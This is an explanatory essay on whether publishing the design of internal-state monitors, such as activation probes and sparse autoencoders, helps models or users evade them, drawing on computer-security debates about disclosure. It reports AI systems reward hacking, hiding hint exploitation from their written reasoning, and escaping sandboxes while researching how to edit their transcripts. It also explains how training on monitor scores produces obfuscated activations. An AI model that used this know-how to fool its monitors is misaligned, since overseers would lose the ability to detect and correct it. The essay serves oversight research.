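# Evasion of internal-state monitors whose design is publicly known

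## What internal-state monitors read, and what it means for their design to be public

An internal-state monitor uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to detect whether some concept or behaviour is present. More familiar monitors read the words a model writes. Developers and researchers build internal-state monitors to detect deception, requests for dangerous help, and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by taking a shortcut the task's designers did not intend. Several groups have published how their monitors work, some with code.

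*Evasion* occurs when a model changes, usually through further training, so that the monitored behaviour persists but the monitor stops reporting it. Whether publishing a monitor's design makes evasion easier is hard to answer in general, because "the design" includes several pieces of information whose usefulness varies greatly between parties. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how monitors work.

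### Activations and layers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. It is a vector, and in a large model it has thousands of entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Activations are attractive to read because anything in the input that affects the output must pass through them, but they are difficult to interpret because no single entry comes with a label. Builders of monitors also have to choose which layer to read, and they often choose one in the middle of the stack or somewhat above it.

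### How a linear probe works

The simplest internal-state monitor is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations labelled for one concept. To build one for deception, a researcher collects texts in which a model deceives and comparable texts in which it does not, runs the model over all of them, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a direction v and an offset b, so that the score

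s(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

comes out high for activations z from the deceptive texts and low for the others. The expression ⟨z, v⟩ is the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two entries. Three deceptive texts give (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), whose average is (4, 1). Three honest texts give (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 3), whose average is (1, 2). Difference-in-means, one standard way to get a direction, subtracts the honest average from the deceptive one, giving v = (3, −1). The midpoint of the averages is (2.5, 1.5), and its inner product with v is 6, so setting b = −6 gives the midpoint a score of zero. The deceptive examples then score 2, 4 and 9, and the honest ones −5, −7 and −3. A new activation, z = (3, 2), scores 9 − 2 − 6 = 1.

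Whether a score of 1 should raise an alarm depends on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Operators usually score a large batch of harmless activations and choose the threshold that gives the false-alarm rate they will accept. Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmless activations score above 1.5 and 50 score above 0.5. An operator who tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1% sets the threshold at 1.5, and the monitor does not flag z. If the operator tolerates 5%, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the monitor flags z.

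A linear probe measures only an activation's component along one direction, here v, so nothing else the activation encodes affects the score. In the example, the activation (4, 5) is some distance from (3, 2) but also scores exactly 1, because the two differ only at right angles to v.

Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds only one inner product per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared several probe designs with medium-sized language models reading the same conversations, and found similar performance for about a millionth of the computation. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect misuse of the company's own models, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*,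 a digest of research from January 2026, those probes matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that combined the probes with Flash, sending it 8% of traffic, made fewer errors than Flash alone.

High accuracy shows that v separates the labelled activations, but not that the model relies on v to produce the behaviour. The obvious test of reliance is to push activations along v and see whether the behaviour changes. *Probing Is Not Enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that most reports on probes omit this test. It cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues of a direction for "evaluation awareness", a model's representation that it is under test. The direction separated the two classes fairly well, with a score of about 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect,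 but steering along it recovered under 5% of the behaviour. This matters for evasion because, if a probe reads something that only accompanies a behaviour, that signal can disappear while the behaviour remains.

### Detectors that start without labels

Unlike a probe, which finds only the concept its builder labelled, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns from unlabelled activations. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. The few non-zero entries are the active *features*, many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. An early demonstration, on a single-layer model, appeared in October 2023 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research.

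If one feature responds to home addresses, for example, its strength can serve as a score, with a threshold chosen as before. A researcher can also fit a probe on top of the features. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, did this in a project with Rakuten on detecting personal information. It trained an SAE on a middle layer of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, froze the SAE, and fitted probes on the feature values. It also fitted ordinary probes on the raw activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that single neurons are also sparse and describable enough to study directly, though much of the field had dismissed them as too tangled to interpret.

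A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) goes further and turns the activation into prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a description; the reconstructor takes only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the recovery accurate. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

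FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The team's NLAs began at 0.3 to 0.4, after a warm-up on ordinary text summaries, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Reconstruction checks a description as a whole but is a poor check on any one sentence of it. Deleting true claims from the descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. The descriptions also contain many plain falsehoods about the text the model was given, though they tend to get the general theme right even when the details are wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical for large-scale monitoring. A probe, by contrast,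 can run on everything. The method suits an auditor who has a limited number of transcripts and time to corroborate the findings, and Anthropic has used it that way before releasing models.

### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published on 17 September 2026, is a good recent example of probes in use. The researchers ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools). They counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. These figures cover much besides flagrant cheating, because the paper's description of reward hacking also includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions call for solving the problem afresh, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task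 is an evaluation.

The monitor is a linear probe like the one worked through above. The team wrote simple synthetic examples in code and computed a direction by difference-in-means. To check whether the direction represented cheating or some accidental feature of the examples, they looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design processors to run fast only during speed tests. Another described a system that converted aerial photographs into street maps and hid information it would need later in a nearly imperceptible signal. Neither passage is code, which is decent evidence that the direction captures something broader than the examples used to compute it.

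Goodfire reports that the probes catch hacks that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, that they work well beyond the data they came from, and that they need little enough compute to run in real time. A developer could then pause a run while a hack is in progress, or find and repair the broken tasks that invite cheating. These claims come from a company with an interest in selling such tools. On a benchmark where half of all rollouts are hacks, a detector that flagged every rollout would be right half the time, so a better measure is how well the probe separates hacks from honest attempts at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

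Researchers disagree about whether probes help with this problem. *Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking* argues that a probe adds little when a simple check can establish the hack. That seems right for hacks that are visible in the output, so the case for reading internals rests on hacks that are not.

### Written reasoning as a weaker guide

Current models usually write out some working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading it is the main alternative to reading activations, and it works fairly well. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those that see only a model's actions, that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose signatories include researchers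 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended investing in the method but warned that it might prove fragile.

A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to show that models sometimes settle on an answer but keep writing out reasoning. Stopping them at that point cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, deliberately produced a starker gap by training a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to exploit hints to the answers of multiple-choice questions. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned a hint. Booth's *TIME* article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, compares the chain of thought to a student's scrap paper and notes that models that suspect they are being observed can be selective about what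 they write there.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both sides of the argument can cite this incident. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. It also quotes the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the agents had researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful, small-scale spoofing. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's activations at any stage. It is also unclear how much anyone would have learned from them. Henry cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December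 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long stretches in complex environments.

The UK AI Security Institute drew on 25 expert interviews for a report on how current oversight methods could degrade. *Loss of Oversight*, a summary of that work, discusses how chain-of-thought monitoring could weaken where it relies on a model's need to write its steps down. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in activations, with no written trace, will become dominant. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) expects technical and commercial pressures that could end the opportunity to monitor chains of thought. If that happens, oversight will depend more on internal-state monitors, and what outsiders know about those monitors will matter more.

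### What "publicly known" can cover

A monitor's design comes apart into at least six items, and developers can publish any of them without the rest.

The least revealing detail is the *type* of monitor, such as a linear probe or a detector built on SAE features. Next is the *training data*, which may be described in outline (Goodfire's "simple synthetic code examples") or released in full. Then comes the *layer* the monitor reads. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic's published probes read all layers of the model, while Google DeepMind's read a single middle one. Anyone who knows these three details and can run the same model could build a similar monitor, though probably not an identical one.

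The *fitted parameters* are the numbers the recipe produces, v and b in the case of a probe. Researchers release these mostly for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published trained NLAs along with their training code. Singhal and Kumar took the detector for their hint-exploiting model from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of interpretability tools that includes relatives of the SAE, instead of training one. However, parameters are specific to a model, because each model arranges its activations differently. The direction (3, −1) is meaningful only in the space where the researcher found it.

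The *threshold* determines which scores have consequences. Monitors also differ in *when they run* and what they score. Google DeepMind's probes score only users' inputs, while Anthropic's also score the model's replies. Booth reports that Anthropic's guardrails flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. A monitor may also run during training, or only in an audit before release.

*Public design* means published knowledge of how a monitor is built. A person can have this knowledge without having the fitted parameters or being able to obtain scores. Computing a score requires v, b and the activation z. A person who uses a commercial model over the internet never receives z, so they could not compute the score for a given message even if they had the complete parameters. But someone who sees the monitor's score after every attempt can tell which attempts it rates as harmless,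 even without knowing how it works. A published description therefore helps people make guesses about a monitor, but they need scores to check those guesses. This distinction is less clear for open models, because anyone can run them and record their activations. For these models, a published recipe comes close to giving access to the scores of a similar monitor.

### Three possible evaders

Whether any of this helps depends on who, or what, is doing the evading.

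A *training process* is the least like an adversary. If a developer lets a monitor's score count towards the reward, training pushes the model towards whatever lowers that score. This *training pressure* requires no knowledge of the monitor's design, because training uses the scores directly, so publishing a paper about the monitor doesn't add to it. Monitors that read text have the same problem. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) observe that penalising the hacks such a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. This pressure is absent if the score is never used in training.

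An *outside user* who wants forbidden help from a model is in the opposite position. This person can read every publication but normally won't see the monitor's scores. A refusal shows only that something blocked the request, which might have been the probe, a second model further down the line, or the model's own training. Publication could plausibly help this user, and the effect is likely to be larger when the model is open.

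The *model itself* could have been trained on a description of the monitor, since the training data of recent models includes a great deal of published research, or it could be given one in a document during a task. It computes the activations that the monitor reads, but this does not mean it can represent them, let alone control them. It normally does not receive the monitor's score.

Evasion, as defined at the outset, need not be intentional. *Deliberate evasion* is narrower and occurs when the model evades the monitor because it represents the monitor and aims to avoid it. A user's intention to get past a filter does not make the model's part in the evasion deliberate, and a training process has no intentions. In *ordinary error*, nothing has changed to defeat the monitor, which was never good at the case in question. Kramár and colleagues found an important instance when existing probes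 failed to generalize from short inputs to long ones.

In the worked example, a deceptive text with the activation (3, 2) scores 1, below the strict threshold of 1.5, so the monitor misses it. If texts of that kind always had this activation, the miss is ordinary error. If their activation used to be (5, 0), which scores 9, and further training moved it, the miss is evasion, and (3, 2) is now what researchers call an *obfuscated activation*, one that the monitor scores as harmless although it accompanies the behaviour. Calling the evasion deliberate would require evidence that the move depended on the model's representing the monitor. The score is 1 in all three cases, so distinguishing evasion from error requires a record of what the monitor flagged before, and showing that the evasion was deliberate requires some further experiment on the model.

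## The argument for keeping a monitor's design secret, and the argument for publishing it

A developer with a working internal-state monitor has to decide how much to tell outsiders about it. The argument for telling them little has four premises:

1. Those who inspect models converge on a few published methods.
2. Knowing a method helps an evader find what it misreads.
3. Some evader can act on that knowledge.
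4. Defenders cannot offset the loss by changing what stays secret.

If all four premises are true, a paper about a common method weakens many monitors at once, and nobody can easily repair them. If one premise is false, the argument is weaker or fails entirely, depending on which one.

### Where the argument for secrecy could fail

Publishing a monitor's weakness does more harm when developers use similar methods. If their methods were unrelated, a paper about one would help an evader against a single developer and reveal little about the rest. But using similar methods also reduces what each developer gains from secrecy, because a developer that adopts a published method has little left to hide. An outsider can guess that it runs a probe on a layer near the middle of the model, and will often be right.

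Publishing a monitor's design does harm only if it helps people find the monitor's mistakes, which it probably does somewhat. Someone who knows that a monitor is a linear probe knows what kind of blind spot to look for, but not which harmful texts the monitor will miss.

The argument for secrecy assumes an evader that can use a published design, and this assumption has to be checked separately for the training process, outside users and the model. Only users and the model could use a paper, and whether the model actually could is an empirical question. If neither could act on a published design, publishing it would be harmless, however much it revealed. If only one could, the design would need to be kept secret only from that one. Keeping it from users means not publishing it, but keeping it from a model might only require filtering some documents out of the training data.

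Finally, if defenders can recover by changing something, publication costs them only the price of the change. Refitting is the obvious candidate.

Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that publishing a monitor's design has a drawback. The argument for secrecy leaves out what defenders gain when outsiders can examine the monitor, which is the main point of the argument for publishing.

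### The case against secret designs in computer security

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, which scramble a message by a fixed procedure that depends on a key, a short piece of secret information. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the most famous requirement in English. It says that a cipher should not depend on secrecy about how it works, and that its users should come to no harm if the enemy steals it. Kerckhoffs wanted all the security to come from the key. An army that loses a cipher machine can then change its keys instead of replacing all its other machines. Claude Shannon later stated the assumption behind this requirement as "the enemy knows the system".

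Another of the six requirements was that the key be easy for correspondents to change. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that people who quote the famous requirement often forget this one. The two requirements belong together, because it is safe to let the enemy have the machine only if something else is secret and replaceable. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, whose principles for protecting computer systems are still standard, added that separating the mechanism from the key lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without any risk that the review itself will compromise it (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars*, 2005).

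Kerckhoffs's principle tells an engineer to design a system as if everything except the key were public. An engineer can follow it without publishing anything, so the case for publication needs further argument. The fullest attempt to make that case for AI is *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, in which Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), of New York University, ask what people who want more transparency in AI can learn from decades of argument about transparency in computer security.

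Security researchers concede that hiding a design can help. If engineers build the best defences they can and then decline to describe them, an attacker has to work out the design before looking for flaws. Researchers object to secrecy as the *main* protection, because it creates false confidence and because closed systems tend to be built worse. An encyclopaedia entry called *Kerckhoffs' Principle* includes a remark by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin that makes the same distinction. A former official had told him that one US security agency assumed the first unit of any new device would go straight to the Kremlin. Bellovin thought there was nothing wrong with the agency trying to keep the device secret anyway. Small secrets can slow an attacker even though they are no substitute for a strong cipher. British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine lost time because they did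 not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

The case for keeping an internal-state monitor's design secret depends on what else would catch the same behaviour if the design leaked. A company that also reads the model's written reasoning, limits what the model can access and tests it before release can keep secret which layer its probe reads, as one more obstacle to evasion. The arguments against obscurity apply fully to a company whose whole safety case rests on a probe that works only while nobody knows about it.

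### Threat models, outside scrutiny and staged disclosure

Hall and colleagues recommend three practices from computer security that bear directly on monitors.

One recommendation is to state a *threat model*, a description of what a system guarantees, against whom, under what conditions, and what it does not protect against. Those who recommend this think AI researchers describe what a method achieves reasonably well but rarely characterise its gaps completely. Ideally, anyone who thinks of a new threat could read a short statement and tell whether the system covers it. For a deception probe, the statement might give its detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the longest inputs its builders tested, and the version of the model they fitted it to. The builders might add that they make no claim about a model whose training used the probe's score. Such statements also help when an assumption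 turns out to be wrong. When cryptographers broke SIDH, a method for agreeing on keys, they noted in the same paper that the attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that would withstand quantum computers, so anyone relying on SIKE could tell at once that they were affected.

A complete public list of what a monitor misses is useful to both auditors and evaders, a tension that Hall and colleagues do not pursue for detectors. Broad conditions, such as "not tested after further training", help an evader very little, but a list of specific topics on which the monitor scores badly helps much more. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for broad conditions than for detailed lists.

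The researchers also recommend inviting outsiders to look for flaws. Programmers know this as Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". RSA, whose encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, offered prizes for factoring particular ones, and people eventually claimed some of them. The US standards agency NIST chooses cryptographic standards through multi-round competitions and requires a full public description of every candidate. As an early example, Gantmann and Akhawe describe how Kerckhoffs broke one cipher of his day after another in print and insisted that this did not make him a bad citizen. He thought that officers who had never studied how ciphers fail would keep making the mistakes that expose their keys.

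Hall and colleagues cite the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who has noted that open code improves security only when people study it and developers promptly fix what they find. To look for a probe's mistakes, a well-meaning outsider also needs much the same thing as an evader, namely the scores the probe gives to particular texts. A paper that describes a probe on a closed commercial model doesn't provide those scores, which makes publication less dangerous but also less useful. Outsiders can criticise the design, and perhaps build something similar on an open model, but they cannot test the original. Terms of service often forbid the necessary experiments, and Hall and colleagues report that developers have instructed some researchers to redact parts of their findings.

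A developer can take a middle course between secrecy and publication by giving only selected people access to a monitor. Computer security has a similar practice called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Most security researchers prefer this to immediate full disclosure, which can expose a flaw to everyone before a fix exists. They also prefer it to permanent silence, because someone else may find the flaw and exploit it secretly. Under the same practice, selected testers could query a deployed probe and report its errors while the developer fixed it.

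The delay makes sense only if a repair is possible. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by Sam Marks, based on a comparison by Jeff Kaufman, that AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, mainly because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. Nobody can patch the human immune system, so people who study dangerous pathogens are more reluctant to publish. The norms of computer security fit well if a monitor's builders can remove a blind spot within weeks. Otherwise, private disclosure only postpones the loss, and the premise that defenders cannot offset it starts to look true.

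A developer may also want secrecy for reasons other than security. Swire (2001) argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that companies with market power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to do the same. A developer that says its monitor must stay secret for safety may be right, but secrecy also protects it from the embarrassment of an outsider showing that the monitor doesn't work.

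### How published attacks changed anonymisation

Hall and colleagues' main example of openness correcting a mistake is *anonymisation*, which means altering personal records so that researchers can still use them but nobody can tell whom they describe. For some years many organisations treated anonymisation as a solved problem. They removed the names from census records, film-viewing histories and students' educational data, then put the records online.

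From around 2000, researchers showed that they could identify people in data from which names had been removed. Latanya Sweeney identified people in American medical data from their date of birth, gender and postal code. Other researchers identified people from Netflix viewing histories, and reporters found one person from searches that AOL had released with numbers in place of names. Some experts had voiced doubts well before this, but according to Hall and colleagues, organisations took the risk seriously only after someone had demonstrated working attacks. Researchers eventually concluded that no technique gave perfect anonymity, and organisations now seem less willing to publish data that could harm people if they were identified.

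The attacks also prompted better theory. Cynthia Dwork and others developed *differential privacy*, which replaces the vague aim of making records anonymous with a condition that a designer can prove. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M for answering questions about them is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

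Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. The condition holds even if everyone knows how M works, because the protection comes from fresh random noise in each answer. In that respect it meets Kerckhoffs's standard without a long-term key.

The example strongly supports the worry about false confidence. A company that has never let an outsider test its monitor is much like an organisation that stripped the names from its records and assumed the job was done. The example supports publishing designs less directly. Whoever attacked the Netflix data already had the data and could compare it with other sources, so secrecy about the anonymisation method would have delayed them only a little. The closest parallel is a monitor on an open model, where anyone can record the activations. With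 a closed model, the developer holds back what an attacker would most need. The parallel is also incomplete because builders of internal-state monitors have no equivalent of differential privacy, and no probe comes with a proof that it will work against someone who knows everything about it.

Hall and colleagues chose the case to illustrate the benefits of openness, but one favourable example cannot show how often the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Openness had drawbacks in this case too, since, as they acknowledge, nobody could unpublish the data.

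### What a monitor's key would be

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's design can be public because its security depends only on keeping the key secret. Applying the principle to a monitor requires finding an equivalent of the key, and the comparison with ciphers is weakest on this point.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs altered to fool a model, adopts Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. It allows the defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

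The type of monitor, the layer and the threshold are all easy to change, but they offer too few combinations to serve as a secret key. A typical modern cipher key has 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. In a model with 80 layers, a secret choice of layer provides only about 6.3 bits (log₂ 80). If the developer also chooses secretly among 10 types of monitor and 100 thresholds, there are 80,000 combinations, or about 16.3 bits. An approximate guess may also be good enough, because neighbouring layers tend to carry similar information, whereas decrypting a message with a good cipher produces nonsense if even one bit of the key is wrong.

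The fitted parameters are hard to keep secret, though they look more promising because the direction v has thousands of entries. Cipher users draw their keys at random, but the builder of a probe *estimates* v from the model, so someone else with the same model and comparable labelled texts will get a similar direction. In the earlier worked example, difference-in-means gave v = (3, −1). Suppose a second researcher, who has never seen v, uses different texts and gets (2.5, −1). The two directions are only about 3 degrees apart, so the two probes will put most activations in nearly the same order.

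That researcher did need the activations, which outsiders cannot get from a commercial model without its weights, the learned numbers that define it. So secret weights, rather than a secret design, protect a closed model's probe from users, and developers already guard the weights for other reasons. But weights work poorly as a secret key, because a company cannot replace them every week and a leak exposes every monitor on that model at once. A company that releases its weights gives up this protection.

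Another difficulty is that a monitor that returns scores to strangers gives away information about its parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes working out a network's parameters from its outputs as similar to a standard attack on ciphers, in which the attacker chooses messages and studies how they are encrypted. Neural networks, unlike ciphers, are not designed mainly to resist such attacks.

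Some researchers have tried to build keys into neural networks. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) is the closest to an internal-state monitor. It detects manipulated inputs by checking a network's activation values, and the key determines which values it checks and how it transforms them. A vendor could sell two versions with different keys, so that inputs crafted to fool one would not fool the other. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds the key into the network itself for the same purpose, but an opponent who can observe the inputs and outputs of one copy can still craft inputs that fool that copy. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key scrambles each image before the classifier receives it, and replacing the key means retraining the classifier. All three papers concern outsiders who alter the inputs to a fixed network, not a network that changes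 under further training, which is the more worrying case for a monitor of deception.

Watermarking shows that a proper key requires designers to plant the signal they will later look for. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes how chip designers can hide a mark of ownership in a chip's layout. A secret key determines, through a standard cryptographic function, which parts of the layout carry the mark and what values they take. Everything else is public. A thief without the key must either disturb a large share of the layout blindly or look for physical traces of the mark. In a monitored model, training rather than the monitor's designers determines where the signal of deception ends up, and anyone who has the model can search for it.

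The closest equivalent to a key would be a secret, random choice among many monitors that all work but make different mistakes. Refitting the monitor would amount to changing the key. This could in theory satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, but only if enough such monitors exist. If every good probe for deception on a given model ends up close to the same direction, a new one adds little for an evader to overcome.

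### Goodhart's law

A cipher protects messages equally well however many people study its design, but measurements of behaviour often become less reliable as more people learn how they work. *Goodhart's law*, an adage from economics, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A tax office might audit every return with deductions above 30% of income because it has found that such returns are often fraudulent. Once the rule is public, fraudulent filers would claim 29%. The office would still flag everyone above 30%, but most of them would now be honest people with unusual expenses, so the rule would no longer track fraud. Evasion of a monitor works the same way, with activations in place of tax returns.

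Hall and colleagues take seriously one difference between AI and security, which is that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game. Developers use metrics throughout, from the first stage of training to the filters they add at the end, so a description that left them out would be badly incomplete. A reader could not use it to look for bias, for instance. Hall and colleagues therefore see important benefits in disclosing metrics, but they concede that full disclosure might make a system inherently less useful for its purpose, a problem they say has no good analogue in security.

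The concession matters less for training than it may seem, because a measure can become a target in two ways. People may learn what it is and adjust their behaviour, as the tax filers did. Or someone may reward a system according to the measure, as happens under training pressure, and in that case publication makes no difference. If a monitor's score counts towards the reward, Goodhart's law is a reason to reconsider using the score that way. It is a reason for secrecy only where an outside user, or perhaps a model, would not know what the monitor measures unless the design were published.

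### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

The claim that security has no good analogue seems too strong, since Swire's 2001 draft contains one. He contrasts two defences for a house, the first of which is a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well on the first intruder, but if that intruder survives or has friends watching, everyone soon knows to walk around it, so secrecy protects it only briefly. Swire thinks most of computer security resembles this case, because attackers can easily try again and tell one another what they learn. A defender can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones in unpredictable places.

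The second defence is a hidden camera. Its secrecy lasts because an intruder can break in many times without learning where the camera is, or that it exists, unless the owner publishes the pictures. Swire concluded that improved security alone probably did not justify making government surveillance software open source, though other reasons might. His conclusion covered software such as Carnivore, which monitored email. Disclosing the details of a hidden camera also makes it less useful, an effect that Hall and colleagues could not match.

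How long secrecy protects an internal-state monitor depends on what happens when it raises an alarm. If it blocks a request, the user sees a refusal and learns a little, even without knowing which safeguard was responsible. Over thousands of attempts by many users this adds up, so keeping the design secret gains the developer some time at best. If the monitor silently records its scores for an auditor, users learn almost nothing from their attempts, and secrecy could last for years. Publishing the design would reveal more in that case, because evaders have no other way to learn it.

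How much attackers learn from each attempt is hard to judge. Swire made it a variable in his later work, but *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that it is harder to estimate than he allowed. A defender who underestimates it will expect an attack to take weeks when it takes far less. Swire agreed in the comments that it was often hard to estimate, but replied that surveillance seemed the one clear case for keeping methods secret.

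His later model, which the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, and different facts about the same monitor plausibly fall into different cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | *Public domain:* that a company uses probes at all | *Open source:* the threat model and overall error rates |
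| **Helps attackers a lot** | *Military:* the exact parameters and threshold of a probe guarding an open model | *Information sharing:* a newly found weakness that nobody has fixed |

The risk of publishing a detail can depend on how specific it is and whether the model is open. Overall error rates are fairly safe to publish, but a user could use error rates for each forbidden topic to choose which topics to try. The parameters of a probe on a closed model are less useful to an outsider than those of a probe on an open one. Swire thought disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them all privately, and when no central authority can make them adopt a fix. A handful of large AI developers could share their findings in confidence, but the many companies and researchers who run open models could not, so publication may be their only way to learn that a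 common kind of probe has a flaw.

### The separate worry about AI capabilities

Some supporters of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, want parts of it kept private because it may also help people make models more capable. Capabilities could then advance faster than the means of controlling them, a concern separate from evasion. They think researchers should withhold such insights from the public but share them freely within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities. They acknowledge that secrecy slows interpretability research, and they tend to think it matters much more for work aimed directly at capabilities.

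This worry about advancing capabilities involves different readers and different facts from the worry about evasion, and it would arise even for a monitor that nobody could evade. An evader would want to know a misuse probe's threshold, which would not help a developer build a stronger model. A rival developer could benefit from a discovery about how models store and combine knowledge, even if it were useless for getting past a filter. The remedies also differ, since a promise not to advance capabilities does not keep a monitor's weaknesses out of a model's training data. Hall and colleagues note that fears of existential risk from spreading AI tools, which people sometimes cite against transparency, have no counterpart in security, so the record of open ciphers and bug bounties offers little guidance on this question.

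## What happens to a monitor when its score is used in training

Research since late 2024 has shown that models can be optimised so that probes and SAE-based detectors miss the behaviour they should catch. Training can therefore cause evasion, but it uses only the monitor's scores, not a published description of the monitor, so the argument for keeping the design secret does not apply to it.

Suppose one developer publishes everything about its probe but never uses the score in training, while another keeps its probe secret but penalises the model during training whenever the score is high. Only the second developer is training the model to lower its probe score.

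Publication can still weaken monitors indirectly. A paper reporting good results from training on a probe may persuade other developers to try it, and the training will then push their models toward evading their monitors. Someone training an open model can also compute the scores from published parameters, although anyone able to do that could usually fit a similar probe themselves. In both cases the damage comes from training on the score, so a developer can avoid it without keeping the design secret.

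Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this kind of evasion "circumvention" in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They think "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each weight, has no such intent.

### Two routes from the score to the model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better-rewarded ones. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. A developer who wants to discourage whatever a monitor detects can subtract the monitor's score s from the task reward r:

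r′ = r − λs,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two attempts at a puzzle both earn a reward of 1, but one of them cheated. The monitor gives the cheating attempt a score of 1 and the honest attempt a score of −1. With λ = 0.4, their rewards become 0.6 and 1.4, so training favours the honest attempt, as intended. But if the monitor failed to detect cheating in another attempt and scored it −1 as well, that attempt's reward would also be 1.4. Training would then favour undetected cheating as strongly as honesty.

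The score can also affect the model more directly. Since a probe computes its score from the activations by simple arithmetic, the training program can calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the score of the *same* text. It can then make the changes that lower the score. Both routes appear in the formula for how the average score changes with the model's weights:

∇E[s(τ)] = E[s(τ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇s(τ)].

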